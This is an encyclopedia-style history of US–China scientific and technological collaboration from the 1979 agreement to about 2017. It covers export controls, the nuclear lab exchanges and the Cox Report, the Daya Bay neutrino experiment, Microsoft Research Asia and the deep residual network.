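# Scientific and technological collaboration between the United States and China since the 1990s

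## The 1979 agreement and how American and Chinese researchers came to work together

From the 1990s to the late 2010s, researchers in the United States and China built the largest scientific partnership between any two countries. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) reports that it was larger than even American collaboration with the whole European Union. Chinese students came to American universities in large numbers, and American technology firms opened laboratories in Beijing. Since about 2018 both governments have narrowed these ties, the United States mainly through prosecutions, export controls and visa rules, and China through limits on data and people. China has also become a scientific power and needs American partners less than it did. This history also bears on the newer question of whether the two countries, which build nearly all of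 the most capable AI systems, could do research together on making them safe.

Scientific and technological collaboration between the United States and China formally began with the Science and Technology Agreement (STA), which President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed in Washington on 31 January 1979, weeks after their governments established diplomatic relations.

### What each side wanted

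Washington wanted the agreement mainly because of the Soviet Union. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sought closer ties with Beijing to weaken Moscow. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024), a history drawn from American and German archives, shows that the administration expected a technologically stronger China to be a better bulwark against the Soviets. In July 1978 Carter sent his science adviser, Frank Press, to Beijing with the heads of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Most of them had little interest in using China against the Soviets. "We really believed that international science cooperation was just a good thing," the head of the National Science Foundation, Richard Atkinson, told DeMarco decades later. American officials also hoped for a share of China's technology market, where France, Japan and West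 Germany were ahead, and perhaps for Chinese oil.

*China's "Great Leap Forward" in Science and Engineering* (Freeman and Huang, 2015) recounts that Chinese universities admitted no new undergraduates for four years during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, and no new graduate students until after 1977. Deng needed to rebuild Chinese science, which he had put at the centre of economic recovery, and agreements with richer countries were a way to get training and equipment quickly. The Americans were willing to expand scientific exchange before the two countries established diplomatic relations. China had more to gain from the science, but its leaders insisted on diplomatic relations first because they wanted concessions on Taiwan and could get help from Europe in the meantime.

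On 1 January 1979, Chinese officials sent the Americans a draft agreement that closely followed China's 1978 agreements with France and West Germany. The Americans replied two days later with a counter-draft that kept much of the text and added a list of fields: agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences and engineering. They also wanted language on intellectual property. Chinese negotiators objected, correctly, that Chinese law at the time provided no basis for it, and the final text left the matter to later, more specific accords. Diplomats added an intellectual property annex in 1991 and amended it in 2018.

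Carter's team had kept Congress out of the negotiations, so legislators asked their questions after the signing. At hearings in 1979 Allen Ertel, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked whether helping China would cause the trade, employment and defence problems that many Americans then associated with the recovery of Japan and Germany. Others raised military uses, intellectual property and the freedom of American researchers in China. Benjamin Huberman of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy estimated that the United States would be the net beneficiary of China's development for 10 to 20 years. In 1987 the same office reported that the United States was benefiting considerably in science and that American agencies had underrated this at first. DeMarco, who argues for keeping the agreement, gives that finding some weight, though the office managed the programme on the American side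 and was therefore assessing its own work.

### An umbrella with agency protocols beneath it

The agreement is short. Its full text, in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* (1979), has eleven articles and commits neither government to any particular project or sum of money. The work itself is arranged through protocols, in which an American agency and a Chinese counterpart choose a subject, settle who pays, and agree on how to treat the results. The first protocol, signed in January 1979, covered high-energy physics. The National Academies' *Protocols and Memoranda of Understanding Under the U.S.-PRC Agreement*, a list based on State Department information from November 1984, gives a separate signing date, renewal date, and pair of responsible bodies for each protocol.

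By 2024, the 1979 agreement covered about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The Departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Health and Human Services held the most. A joint commission of senior officials plans the work and is supposed to meet every year. The White House science office runs the American side, and the Ministry of Science and Technology runs the Chinese side. Presidents have been able to renew the agreement without a Senate vote because it is not a treaty that needs ratification.

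The agreement runs for five years at a time. For most of its history, the two governments renewed it as a formality without changing the text, but the latest renewal, in December 2024, followed more than a year of short extensions and then a lapse. Under Article 11, ending the agreement does not end the protocols made under it, so a lapse does not by itself cancel a joint project on influenza or crop disease. Experts disagree about how much would change if the agreement ended permanently.

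The Congressional Research Service describes the STA as governing scientific work by the American government. For universities and other institutions, Article 4 only encourages contacts, though its wording is broader than in most American agreements of this kind, which DeMarco traces to the Chinese template. A chemist in Michigan, for example, needs no protocol to write a paper with a chemist in Nanjing.

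### Other routes, and who has to give permission

Government programmes need the consent of both governments by construction. Much of the rest of the partnership grew up with far less official involvement.

University researchers mostly find their own collaborators. They meet at a conference, or one was once the other's student, and they start sharing data. The American researchers need no licence as long as the work stays within open research, which has a precise legal meaning discussed below.

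Students and migrants need an American visa and, in the early years, also needed Chinese approval to leave. By Freeman and Huang's figures, China sent barely 2,000 people abroad to study between 1978 and 1982, most of them visiting researchers whom the government had picked to suit its own goals. The few who could pay their own way needed official approval too. Numbers rose through the 1980s, and the United States was the most popular destination. Freeman and Huang argue that this movement of people, and the research links that came with it, let China reach the scientific frontier much faster than it could have at home. If they are right, visa policy has probably mattered more to the partnership than anything in the STA.

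Company laboratories are another arrangement, in which an American firm hires Chinese researchers in Beijing or Shanghai to work on its own problems. The firm needs Chinese registration to operate, and an American export licence for some of the technology it might send over. Researchers can also use one another's work through conferences and published software without having met. Under American export law, a student in Hefei does not need permission to download code that a Californian group has posted online, with some exceptions for encryption. An author does not need permission to submit work to an open conference with the intention of making it public, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) treats such submissions as published information.

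### Dual-use technology and export controls

Governments intervene in research collaboration mainly because of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. An infrared camera, for example, can help a firefighter see through smoke or a soldier aim at night. American officials faced this problem from the start. They approved the planned collaboration on communications satellites despite its obvious military uses.

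An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it. The Entity List, for instance, names organisations that cannot receive controlled items without a licence. In 1979 the United States also coordinated its controls with allies through a committee called CoCom, and Chinese and American applicants complained of long waits. The Reagan administration moved China into a less restricted category in 1981.

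None of this required a change to the STA, because Article 6 makes all joint activity subject to each country's own laws. DeMarco concludes that the agreement was never the source of the security problems people attribute to it, and that rewriting it would not remove them. The text supports this conclusion on technology transfer, since signing the STA did not loosen export controls and Washington could later tighten them without amending it.

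Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. *Deemed exports*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of an engineer in New Mexico who shows controlled infrared camera technology to a Chinese national there. The law may treat the transfer as if it had taken place in China. The rule does not cover naturalised citizens or permanent residents, so a Chinese-born professor with a green card can work freely with material that her doctoral student, on a visa, might need a licence to see.

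On its own, that rule could make an ordinary American laboratory unworkable. But Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *Deemed Exports*, says that most university research involves no deemed export. The reason is usually an exemption that dates from the Cold War.

### The fundamental research exclusion

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was getting military technology from university laboratories. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel reported in 1982 that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific publication.

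President Ronald Reagan's administration built on that finding in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, which excludes product development and proprietary industrial research. The products of federally funded fundamental research were to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the agency was to classify the research, preferably before awarding the grant. In principle, this leaves no category of research that is unclassified but still sensitive.

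The directive made an exception for any restrictions that existing statutes allowed. Physics Today called this a loophole in 1987 and reported that Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had told agencies in a covering memorandum that they kept any power over unclassified information that Congress had given them. The directive was always a presidential policy subject to the export laws, which made it weaker than its admirers sometimes suppose.

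The export regulations now contain their own version of the directive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes such results from the controls if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. The rule is wider than the directive in that it does not require federal funding, so a company's research can qualify. But it does not cover everything used in a project. A chip manufacturer's confidential process manual stays controlled even when a professor uses it for work that will appear in a journal. If the researchers accept a sponsor's right to veto publication, the exclusion does not apply until that restriction ends, although a short delay to protect a patent does not affect the exclusion.

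The test is whether the research is open, regardless of the sensitivity of the subject or the nationality of a co-author. An American and a Chinese scientist could therefore study a clearly dual-use problem together without a licence, provided they used no controlled inputs and intended to publish. The US government wrote the rule with the Soviet Union in mind, but it became the legal basis for most university collaboration with China.

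### What a joint paper measures

Much of the collaboration needs no permission, so no government office has a full record of it. Researchers therefore measure it by counting papers with at least one author at an American institution and one at a Chinese institution, which is easy to do with databases such as the Web of Science. The count is based on institutional addresses, so a Chinese citizen at the University of Michigan counts as an American author. It also leaves out students who learn a method and take it home, and company laboratories that never publish.

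Growth in China's total output also makes counts of joint papers hard to interpret. Jin and Rousseau (2005), in *China's Quantitative Expansion Phase*, found that papers by Chinese scientists with co-authors from any foreign country rose from 1,858 in 1991 to 10,200 in 2003, about five and a half times. Most of the rise came from Chinese scientists publishing more overall, since their total output was doubling every 4.7 years and their joint papers every 4.2 years. Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers also make up a different share of each country's output, so Wagner, Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2014), in *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science*, plotted them against both totals. Collaboration intensity addresses both problems by dividing the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two totals (the square root of their product).

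### Where things stood around 1990

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Washington suspended arms sales and high-level official contacts, and many Chinese students in the United States sought to stay. About 54,000 people eventually gained permanent residence under a law that Congress passed for them in 1992. Despite this loss, the Chinese government kept letting students go to the United States. Freeman and Huang speculate that its reasons included the need for expertise available nowhere else.

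China needed to build up its science. In 1990 its universities awarded only 5 to 7 percent as many science and engineering doctorates as American universities did. Jin and Rousseau's fitted curve puts China, including Hong Kong, at about 1 percent of the world's indexed scientific papers in 1991. *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science* (Zhou and Leydesdorff, 2009) gives shares of 1.69 percent for China and 34.73 percent for the United States in 1993. These paper counts understate Chinese science somewhat, because the index covered only a dozen Chinese journals at the start of the decade. But scientists abroad read little else from China, and researchers based there published fewer papers in international journals than Chinese-born researchers working in other countries.

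## Government and university science, 1990 to 2017

Much of the partnership in the 1990s grew from Chinese scientists already in the United States. After the Tiananmen killings, President George H. W. Bush vetoed a bill to protect Chinese students, then gave them similar protection by executive order. The Chinese Student Protection Act of 1992 let Chinese nationals stay permanently if they had been in the country between June 1989 and April 1990.

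Most later students also stayed in the United States. In the 2000s, about nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering were still there five years later. The number of Chinese students at American universities, in all subjects, rose from about 40,000 in 1990 to about 350,000 in 2016. American laboratories gained skilled staff, and China lost many of its best graduates. But those who stayed often kept working with old classmates, and those who returned to China kept their American contacts.

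Chinese officials had wanted those contacts from early on. In 1981 Vice Premier Fang Yi asked Louis Rosen, a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, how China could catch up in science. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Rosen advised sending hundreds of young scientists abroad every year, for at least a year each. Fang then asked whether Los Alamos would take some. One early visitor, Sun Zuxun, spent 1982 and 1983 at the laboratory's particle accelerator. He later ran the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory near Beijing, and led the group that built China's system for tracking nuclear material.

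### Folic acid in 21 Chinese counties

Neural tube defects such as spina bifida form in the first 28 days of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. Earlier trials had shown that folic acid prevents many of these defects, but those trials used larger doses or combined it with other vitamins. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Beijing Medical University wanted to know whether 400 micrograms of folic acid alone would work. China suited the study because parts of the north had very high rates of these defects and few women there took vitamins.

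From 1993 to 1995, health workers in one northern and two southern Chinese provinces registered women who were preparing to marry or were newly pregnant. They offered each woman a daily folic acid pill through the first three months of pregnancy and kept monthly records. *Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China* (1999), whose lead author was R. J. Berry of the CDC, reports on 130,142 women who took the pills at some point and 117,689 who did not. In the north, the rate of neural-tube defects was 4.8 per 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no pills and 1.0 among those who took them around conception. In the south, the rates were 1.0 and 0.6. Northern women who took more than 80 percent of their pills had an 85 percent lower risk.

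Nobody assigned the women to groups at random, though people often call this study a trial. Women who accepted the pills may have been healthier or better off than those who refused. That could explain some of the estimated 41 percent reduction in the south, which had a confidence interval of 3 to 64 percent. It is much less likely to explain the fall in the north, especially since randomised trials had already shown that folic acid works.

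The southern result mattered most to Americans because, as CDC (2005) pointed out, the underlying rate there was close to the American one. It came too late to prompt the main American policy, which required folic acid in enriched flour from 1998. The Chinese government added free supplements for rural women to its public health programme in 2009.

### The nuclear laboratories

The most sensitive joint work of the 1990s involved the institutions that design the two countries' nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited China in March 1994. The Soviet Union had recently collapsed, and American scientists were helping Russian laboratories guard their plutonium and uranium. Hecker wanted to know whether China's nuclear materials were also poorly guarded. At Sun's institute, he found that security practices were lax or missing.

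The State Department approved an exchange that July. Hecker had proposed starting with basic physics, to build trust, and then moving on to weapons safety, but officials confined the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Representatives of six government bodies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, reviewed the contacts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes how the programme worked, from the perspective of the project manager at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory. Each side paid its own costs, unlike in the Russian programme, where the United States sent money to Russia.

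Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing in June 1998 of how to protect a room full of nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans supplied sensors, entry controls and accounting software. Chinese institutes turned down another American proposal, to compare seismic recordings of mining blasts in the two countries. One institute worried that the data would help outsiders calculate the size of China's past nuclear tests.

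The Chinese side had reason to be careful, because American visitors had been learning about Chinese tests for years. When a Los Alamos group toured the Lop Nur test site in 1990, three of its five members worked in or with intelligence, and Hecker writes that their hosts knew this. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the United States could later estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely because of what American visitors had learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels.

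### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

In June 1998, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. It first investigated whether two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its missiles while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. This accusation held up fairly well. The government charged both companies with breaking export rules, and Loral later paid $14 million and Hughes $32 million.

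The committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories in October. Its report, published in redacted form in May 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. The main evidence was a set of documents a Chinese informant had brought to the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. They contained classified details of the W-88, a submarine-launched warhead, and information about six other warheads.

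The documents proved that China had obtained American secrets, but not who had supplied them or how far Chinese weapons depended on them. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that espionage had probably sped up Chinese weapons work, but that they could not separate its contribution from those of open publications and China's own research. The Cox committee's report drew stronger conclusions, relying heavily on the more alarming of two conflicting damage estimates by senior Energy Department officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*. A presidential panel under former senator Warren Rudman agreed with the intelligence agencies, the Arms Control Association reported, but the panel also severely criticized security at the Energy Department.

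The case against the laboratory exchange was weaker. The Cox Report suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists were meeting without proper controls. Marco Di Capua replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. Di Capua was defending the programme, but Prindle had described the same controls in 1998, before the committee turned to the laboratories, and Hecker complains that there were too many. These accounts do not rule out that secrets slipped out in conversation. The government cancelled the exchange, although the committee produced no public evidence that the stolen warhead data had come through it.

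Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had done much to open contacts with China, objected more broadly in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had listed losses without weighing them against what the United States had gained. The Lop Nur visits were one such gain.

Investigators looking for a spy had meanwhile focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos. In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the laboratory fired Lee two days later. Warhead details like those in the informant's documents had also circulated among other laboratories, contractors and military offices, so the documents did not show that the information had come from Los Alamos, let alone from Lee. That December prosecutors charged Lee with copying large amounts of restricted data to insecure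 computers and tapes, but they never charged him with espionage. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement by arguing that his release could upset the nuclear balance.

The case against Lee collapsed in September 2000, when he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information and the judge apologised for the government's treatment of him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a privacy suit. Hecker, who ran the laboratory for much of Lee's time there, still regards the security violations as egregious. Lee did copy restricted information, but investigators never showed that China received any of it.

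Chinese and American nuclear specialists later resumed work on civilian nuclear security, but their weapons laboratories did not resume direct exchanges. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing for reviving the laboratory exchanges.

### Neutrinos at Daya Bay

Open physics was much less affected. In 2003 Kam-Biu Luk of the University of California, Berkeley, began looking for a nuclear power station where he could study neutrinos, very light particles that barely interact with matter. Neutrinos come in three types and change from one to another as they travel. Physicists describe these changes with three "mixing angles", and had by then measured only two. Luk chose Daya Bay, on the coast near Hong Kong, where powerful reactors stood beside hills that could shield detectors from cosmic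 rays.

Reactors produce electron antineutrinos. The chance that one of them is still an electron antineutrino when it reaches a detector is approximately

P = 1 − sin²(2θ₁₃) × sin²(Δm²L / 4E)

where θ₁₃ is the unknown angle, L the distance, E the particle's energy, and Δm² a difference between the squared masses of neutrinos. If θ₁₃ is zero, P is always 1 and none go missing. A previous experiment in France had been unable to tell a small loss from errors in its estimates of the reactor's output and the detector's efficiency. The Daya Bay team dealt with this by building eight nearly identical detectors, four close to the reactors and four more than 1.5 kilometres away, and comparing their counts. Most of the errors then cancel out.

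South Korean and French teams were also trying to measure the angle θ₁₃, so the collaboration started with only six detectors in place. After 55 days of full operation, the far detectors had recorded clearly fewer antineutrinos than expected from the near detectors' measurements. *A Decade of Discoveries by the Daya Bay Reactor Neutrino Experiment* (Jaffe, 2021) gives the first value of sin²(2θ₁₃) as 0.092, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.016 and a significance of 5.2 standard deviations. The collaboration announced the result in March 2012, and the Korean team confirmed it about a month later. The experiment had recorded over six million antineutrinos by the time it closed in December 2020. Jaffe, a member of the collaboration, expects its final measurement of the angle to remain the most precise for decades.

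The two countries each paid for half of the detectors, and China also paid for the tunnels and halls. The Department of Energy (2013) put the American share at $35.5 million. American estimates for a similar experiment in the United States were around $100 million. Cofield, in *Cultures Collaborate at Daya Bay*, reports that the partners argued over whose safety rules to follow and waited a year for Chinese approval of the radioactive material they needed for testing. The power station ignored Luk's first approach and responded only when Chinese colleagues got involved. Money was tight on both sides, and Yifang Wang, who led the Chinese team and had earlier worked at MIT and Stanford, told Cofield that raising all the funds in China would have been hard.

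### Clean energy and influenza

The Clean Energy Research Center had a more commercial aim, which made ownership of the results a problem from the start. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in November 2009, and the State Department described it as a jointly funded $150 million programme. Each government paid its own researchers, who worked on cleaner coal, electric and hybrid vehicles, and energy use in buildings.

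Before starting work, each team had to agree on a technology management plan, which set out who would own any inventions and committed members to negotiate licences in good faith. One American participant used the plan to settle a dispute with a Chinese company that wanted exclusive rights to a technology. The plans were less effective at getting companies to share technology they already owned. GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), an audit for Congress, found that American participants had shared such technology with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Some companies doubted that Chinese courts would protect them, and several were wary of sharing with any potential competitor, Chinese or not.

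The vehicle researchers did exchange battery test data, which saved each side months of charging and discharging. Coal researchers used figures from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one and found that capture could cost much less than they had first estimated.

The auditors counted 15 products and 26 patent applications by the end of 2015, for $47.5 million of Energy Department money. They could not say whether this was good value, because the department had never set targets. The participants they interviewed reported no significant problems with how the department handled intellectual property. This is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because the auditors asked only 12 organisations about it, and companies risk little when they share very little intellectual property.

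Health agencies collaborated more easily because both countries wanted early warning of new diseases. From 2004, the US CDC helped China's National Influenza Center expand its network of laboratories and hospitals that test for flu. On 31 March 2013, the day China reported the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu, its scientists published the virus's genetic sequences. American researchers could then start on a vaccine from synthetic genes before they received a sample of the virus. The State Department reported that even the Pentagon held exchanges with China on pandemic response and disease surveillance.

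### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

In space research, by contrast, Congress restricted collaboration. In April 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to a spending bill that barred the agency from using its money to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies, or to host official Chinese visitors. Congress has renewed the ban every year. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials implicated in human rights abuses.

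The original ban also covered the White House science office, which runs the American side of the STA. Justice Department lawyers advised that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way, and the office continued its work.

Wolf argued that the Chinese army ran much of the space programme, that China was spying on American technology, and that its government abused human rights. The army's role was publicly documented. The spying claim was harder to test at NASA, which had few joint projects with China. In 2013 Wolf publicised the case of Bo Jiang, a Chinese researcher who had worked under contract at a NASA centre. The FBI arrested Jiang while he was boarding a flight to Beijing, but prosecutors found no classified or export-controlled material on his devices. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for misusing a NASA laptop to download films and pornography.

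That same year, NASA officials turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on planets outside the solar system, and several American astronomers said they would boycott it. Wolf objected that the law covered only bilateral work and did not require the exclusion. Officials had cautiously applied the law well beyond its text, and NASA reversed the decision.

### Talent programmes and the growth of joint papers

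China wanted more of its scientists to return from abroad. The Chinese Academy of Sciences started its Hundred Talents programme in 1994, and in 2008 the Communist Party's personnel department launched the larger Thousand Talents programme. Thousand Talents offered established researchers a one-off payment of about a million yuan, laboratory funds and a senior post. Few would give up an American professorship, so a part-time version let them keep their jobs and spend a couple of months a year in China.

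American universities raised few objections at the time. Offering money to attract scientists was normal, and many universities wanted a presence in China for recruiting students and sharing equipment. Some announced their professors' awards as honours. A part-time post also made joint research easier, because the same person could supervise students in both countries. But two institutions could pay for the same person's time without either knowing the full terms, which later became central to federal investigations.

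According to Simon and Wagner, joint papers grew at double-digit annual rates from 2005 to 2017, when they peaked at about 55,000. By then, more than a fifth of American papers with a foreign co-author had a Chinese one. Simon and Wagner describe an exchange in which Americans brought frontier knowledge and leading universities, and the Chinese brought large data sets, unusual research problems and a growing number of trained scientists. This description fits the folic acid study well but Daya Bay less well, because China also co-led that experiment and paid for more of it.

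Martins and Schwaag Serger (2023), in Issues in Science and Technology, calculate that since about 2017 joint papers have made up a larger share of American output than of Chinese output. Both countries have the same number of joint papers, so the difference arose because China began publishing more papers in total than the United States. Losing the joint papers would now cut American output by a larger share than Chinese output.

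## Company laboratories across the Pacific, 1998 to 2017

American technology companies opened laboratories in China mainly to hire its engineers and reach its customers. According to Chinese commerce ministry figures cited in The Abacus, a newsletter on AI in Asia, fewer than 20 multinationals had research institutes in the country before 1997, and 750 had them by 2005. Rick Rashid, who ran Microsoft's research division, gave both reasons in Microsoft's *Meeting of the Minds* (2002) and added that researchers in Beijing would better understand what Chinese users needed. One such need was a fast way to type thousands of Chinese characters on a Western keyboard.

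Some companies also came under pressure to share technology. In certain industries, Chinese law required foreign firms to form joint ventures, companies jointly owned with Chinese partners. In insurance and aviation, for example, the foreign share also had to stay below half (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese officials used these rules, and their power over licences, to make companies hand over technology.

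When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised not to require foreign companies to transfer technology. Officials therefore had good reason to keep such demands out of writing, which makes it hard to establish how common they were. In a 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council, about a fifth of companies said they had been asked to transfer technology in the previous three years, more often by a Chinese company than by the government.

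### How a joint venture passed on skills

A local partner can learn more from a joint venture than from a purchase, because its engineers have to understand the technology to adapt it. AMD, an American chip designer that had lost money for several years, set up one of the most disputed examples in 2016. Its partner, THATIC, an investment company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agreed to pay $293 million plus royalties to use AMD's designs for server processors.

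AMD and THATIC formed two companies. AMD owned 51 percent of the first, which held the licensed designs. THATIC owned 70 percent of the second, which adapted the designs and sold the finished chips in China. This arrangement let AMD keep formal control of the intellectual property while Chinese engineers worked with it. The first processors went on sale in 2018 and closely resembled AMD's own, with Chinese encryption methods added.

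American critics said that AMD had given China a technology it had struggled to develop. AMD replied that it had briefed the Commerce and Defense Departments from 2015, that no agency had objected, and that faster processors were already on the market. Both accounts can be true, because export rules at the time were based mainly on how powerful a chip was, while the more lasting benefit to China was probably the experience its engineers gained from working through a modern processor design. The Commerce Department put the ventures on the Entity List in 2019.

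### Microsoft Research Asia

In 1998 Bill Gates chose Kai-Fu Lee to set up a Microsoft laboratory in China, for which the company needed no Chinese partner. Lee was a Taiwanese-born specialist in speech recognition who had studied at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Apple. That November Microsoft (1998) announced that it would spend about $80 million over six years on the laboratory, which had five employees and planned to grow to 100. Microsoft said from the start that it would help China build a strong information technology industry, and the responsible minister, Wu Jichuan, publicly endorsed the plan. Critics have since complained that the laboratory strengthened Chinese technology.

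Lee first had to find experienced scientists. According to *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* (Wang, 2016), a magazine history based on interviews with the founders, many Chinese researchers in the United States turned him down. They said that mainland China was no place to do research and that Lee, being from Taiwan, could not know this. The first prominent recruit was Ya-Qin Zhang, who ran a laboratory at Sarnoff, a research company in New Jersey. His decision helped persuade Hongjiang Zhang to leave Hewlett-Packard in California. By the laboratory's first anniversary, nearly 20 scientists had moved back from abroad.

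The laboratory also hired dozens of new PhDs from Chinese universities. They were often excellent programmers but had never written for an international conference. Harry Shum, who had moved from Microsoft's headquarters to lead the graphics group, was dismayed by their theses. Many papers began with a long preamble and said little about what the experiments showed. Senior staff sent papers back for dozens of revisions, and Shum's wife helped correct the English. Hongjiang Zhang once lost his temper with a student who had accepted all his edits without reading them.

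Ya-Qin Zhang, who took over from Lee in 2000, told researchers to publish only in the leading international journals and conferences and to stay out of Chinese prize competitions. Zhang feared they would otherwise get into the habit of publishing many second-rate papers to meet targets. The laboratory published its first paper at SIGGRAPH, the main conference on computer graphics, in 2000. It published seven there in 2003 and nine in 2005, about a tenth of the conference's papers.

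University students interned at the laboratory, and some earned doctorates through programs it ran jointly with universities. China also accredited it to train postdoctoral researchers with Tsinghua University. It was renamed Microsoft Research Asia in 2001, and by 2004 it had about 150 full-time researchers and 200 interns. Wang reports that by 2016 it had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, of whom more than 500 were working at large Chinese technology companies and more than 100 were teaching at leading universities.

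Many senior staff also moved to Chinese companies. Wang Jian left for Alibaba in 2008 and built its cloud computing business. Hongjiang Zhang became chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, and Ya-Qin Zhang became president of the search company Baidu. They told Wang that their work had come to feel remote from Chinese life, because people around them used Baidu and Tencent's chat software instead of Microsoft's equivalents. As Chinese internet companies grew, they could offer researchers far more users, and Microsoft could do little to keep its staff.

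Estimates of the laboratory's influence depend on who counts as a graduate. *Growing a generation of computer scientists*, published by Microsoft Research for the laboratory's twentieth anniversary, put the number of alumni at around 7,000 worldwide. Baining Guo, one of the laboratory's senior scientists, added that "some say" it produced over half of China's technology leaders. Guo gave no source, and the claim is best read as a measure of the laboratory's reputation.

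The laboratory was a good investment for Microsoft. By 2002 it had supplied speech recognition and anti-piracy features for Office and contributed to international standards for video compression. Its Chinese typing software made fewer errors when converting whole sentences, and Microsoft later used some of the improvements for Japanese. In 2003 the company added an engineering centre in Beijing to turn more of the research into products.

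### The deep residual network

The laboratory's best-known work, in 2015, was on deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Jian Sun, a senior researcher, had put together a small team. According to *【校友建功立业风采】张祥雨*, Xi'an Jiaotong University's profile of team member Xiangyu Zhang, Zhang had written software for training networks on several graphics processors at once, while Kaiming He had worked on image reconstruction and Shaoqing Ren on faces. Ren and Zhang were still doctoral students in the laboratory's joint programmes.

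They tested their networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual error rate was the share of test images for which a program's five best guesses did not include the correct label. A common estimate of human error was 5.1 percent. Google had won the 2014 contest with 6.66 percent, and the Beijing team had reached 4.94 percent earlier in 2015.

More layers had generally brought better results, but only up to a point. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers. The 18-layer network's first guess was wrong on 27.94 percent of the validation images, and the 34-layer network's on 28.54 percent. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, so the problem was not overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and then does badly on new ones.

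This was puzzling, because a deeper network should always be able to match a shallower one. If someone copied the 18 trained layers and added 16 more that passed on their input unchanged, the new network would give exactly the same answers as the old one. A solution at least that good therefore existed, but the training method was not finding it.

The team's remedy was to build the "pass it on unchanged" option into the network. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added each block's input to its output:

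y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to a block, F(x) is what its layers compute, and y is the block's output. The layers only have to learn F(x), a correction to the input called the residual, instead of the whole output. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push F(x) towards zero, which is easier than training several layers to reproduce their input exactly. The addition needs almost no extra computing and, in its simplest form, gives the network no extra parameters to learn.

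With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 percent, compared with 27.88 percent for an 18-layer network of the same kind. Adding layers now reduced the error, and the team went on to train a 152-layer network. A combination of six networks of different depths won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a five-guess error of 3.57 percent, compared with 4.82 percent for the best earlier result in the paper's comparison.

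On a smaller set of images, the Beijing team's network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty but did worse on new images than its network with 110, probably because of overfitting. Researchers in Switzerland had already used shortcuts around layers in their "highway networks", published the same year, which could learn to close the shortcuts. The Beijing team's shortcuts were simpler and always open, and the team showed that they still brought gains in accuracy beyond 100 layers.

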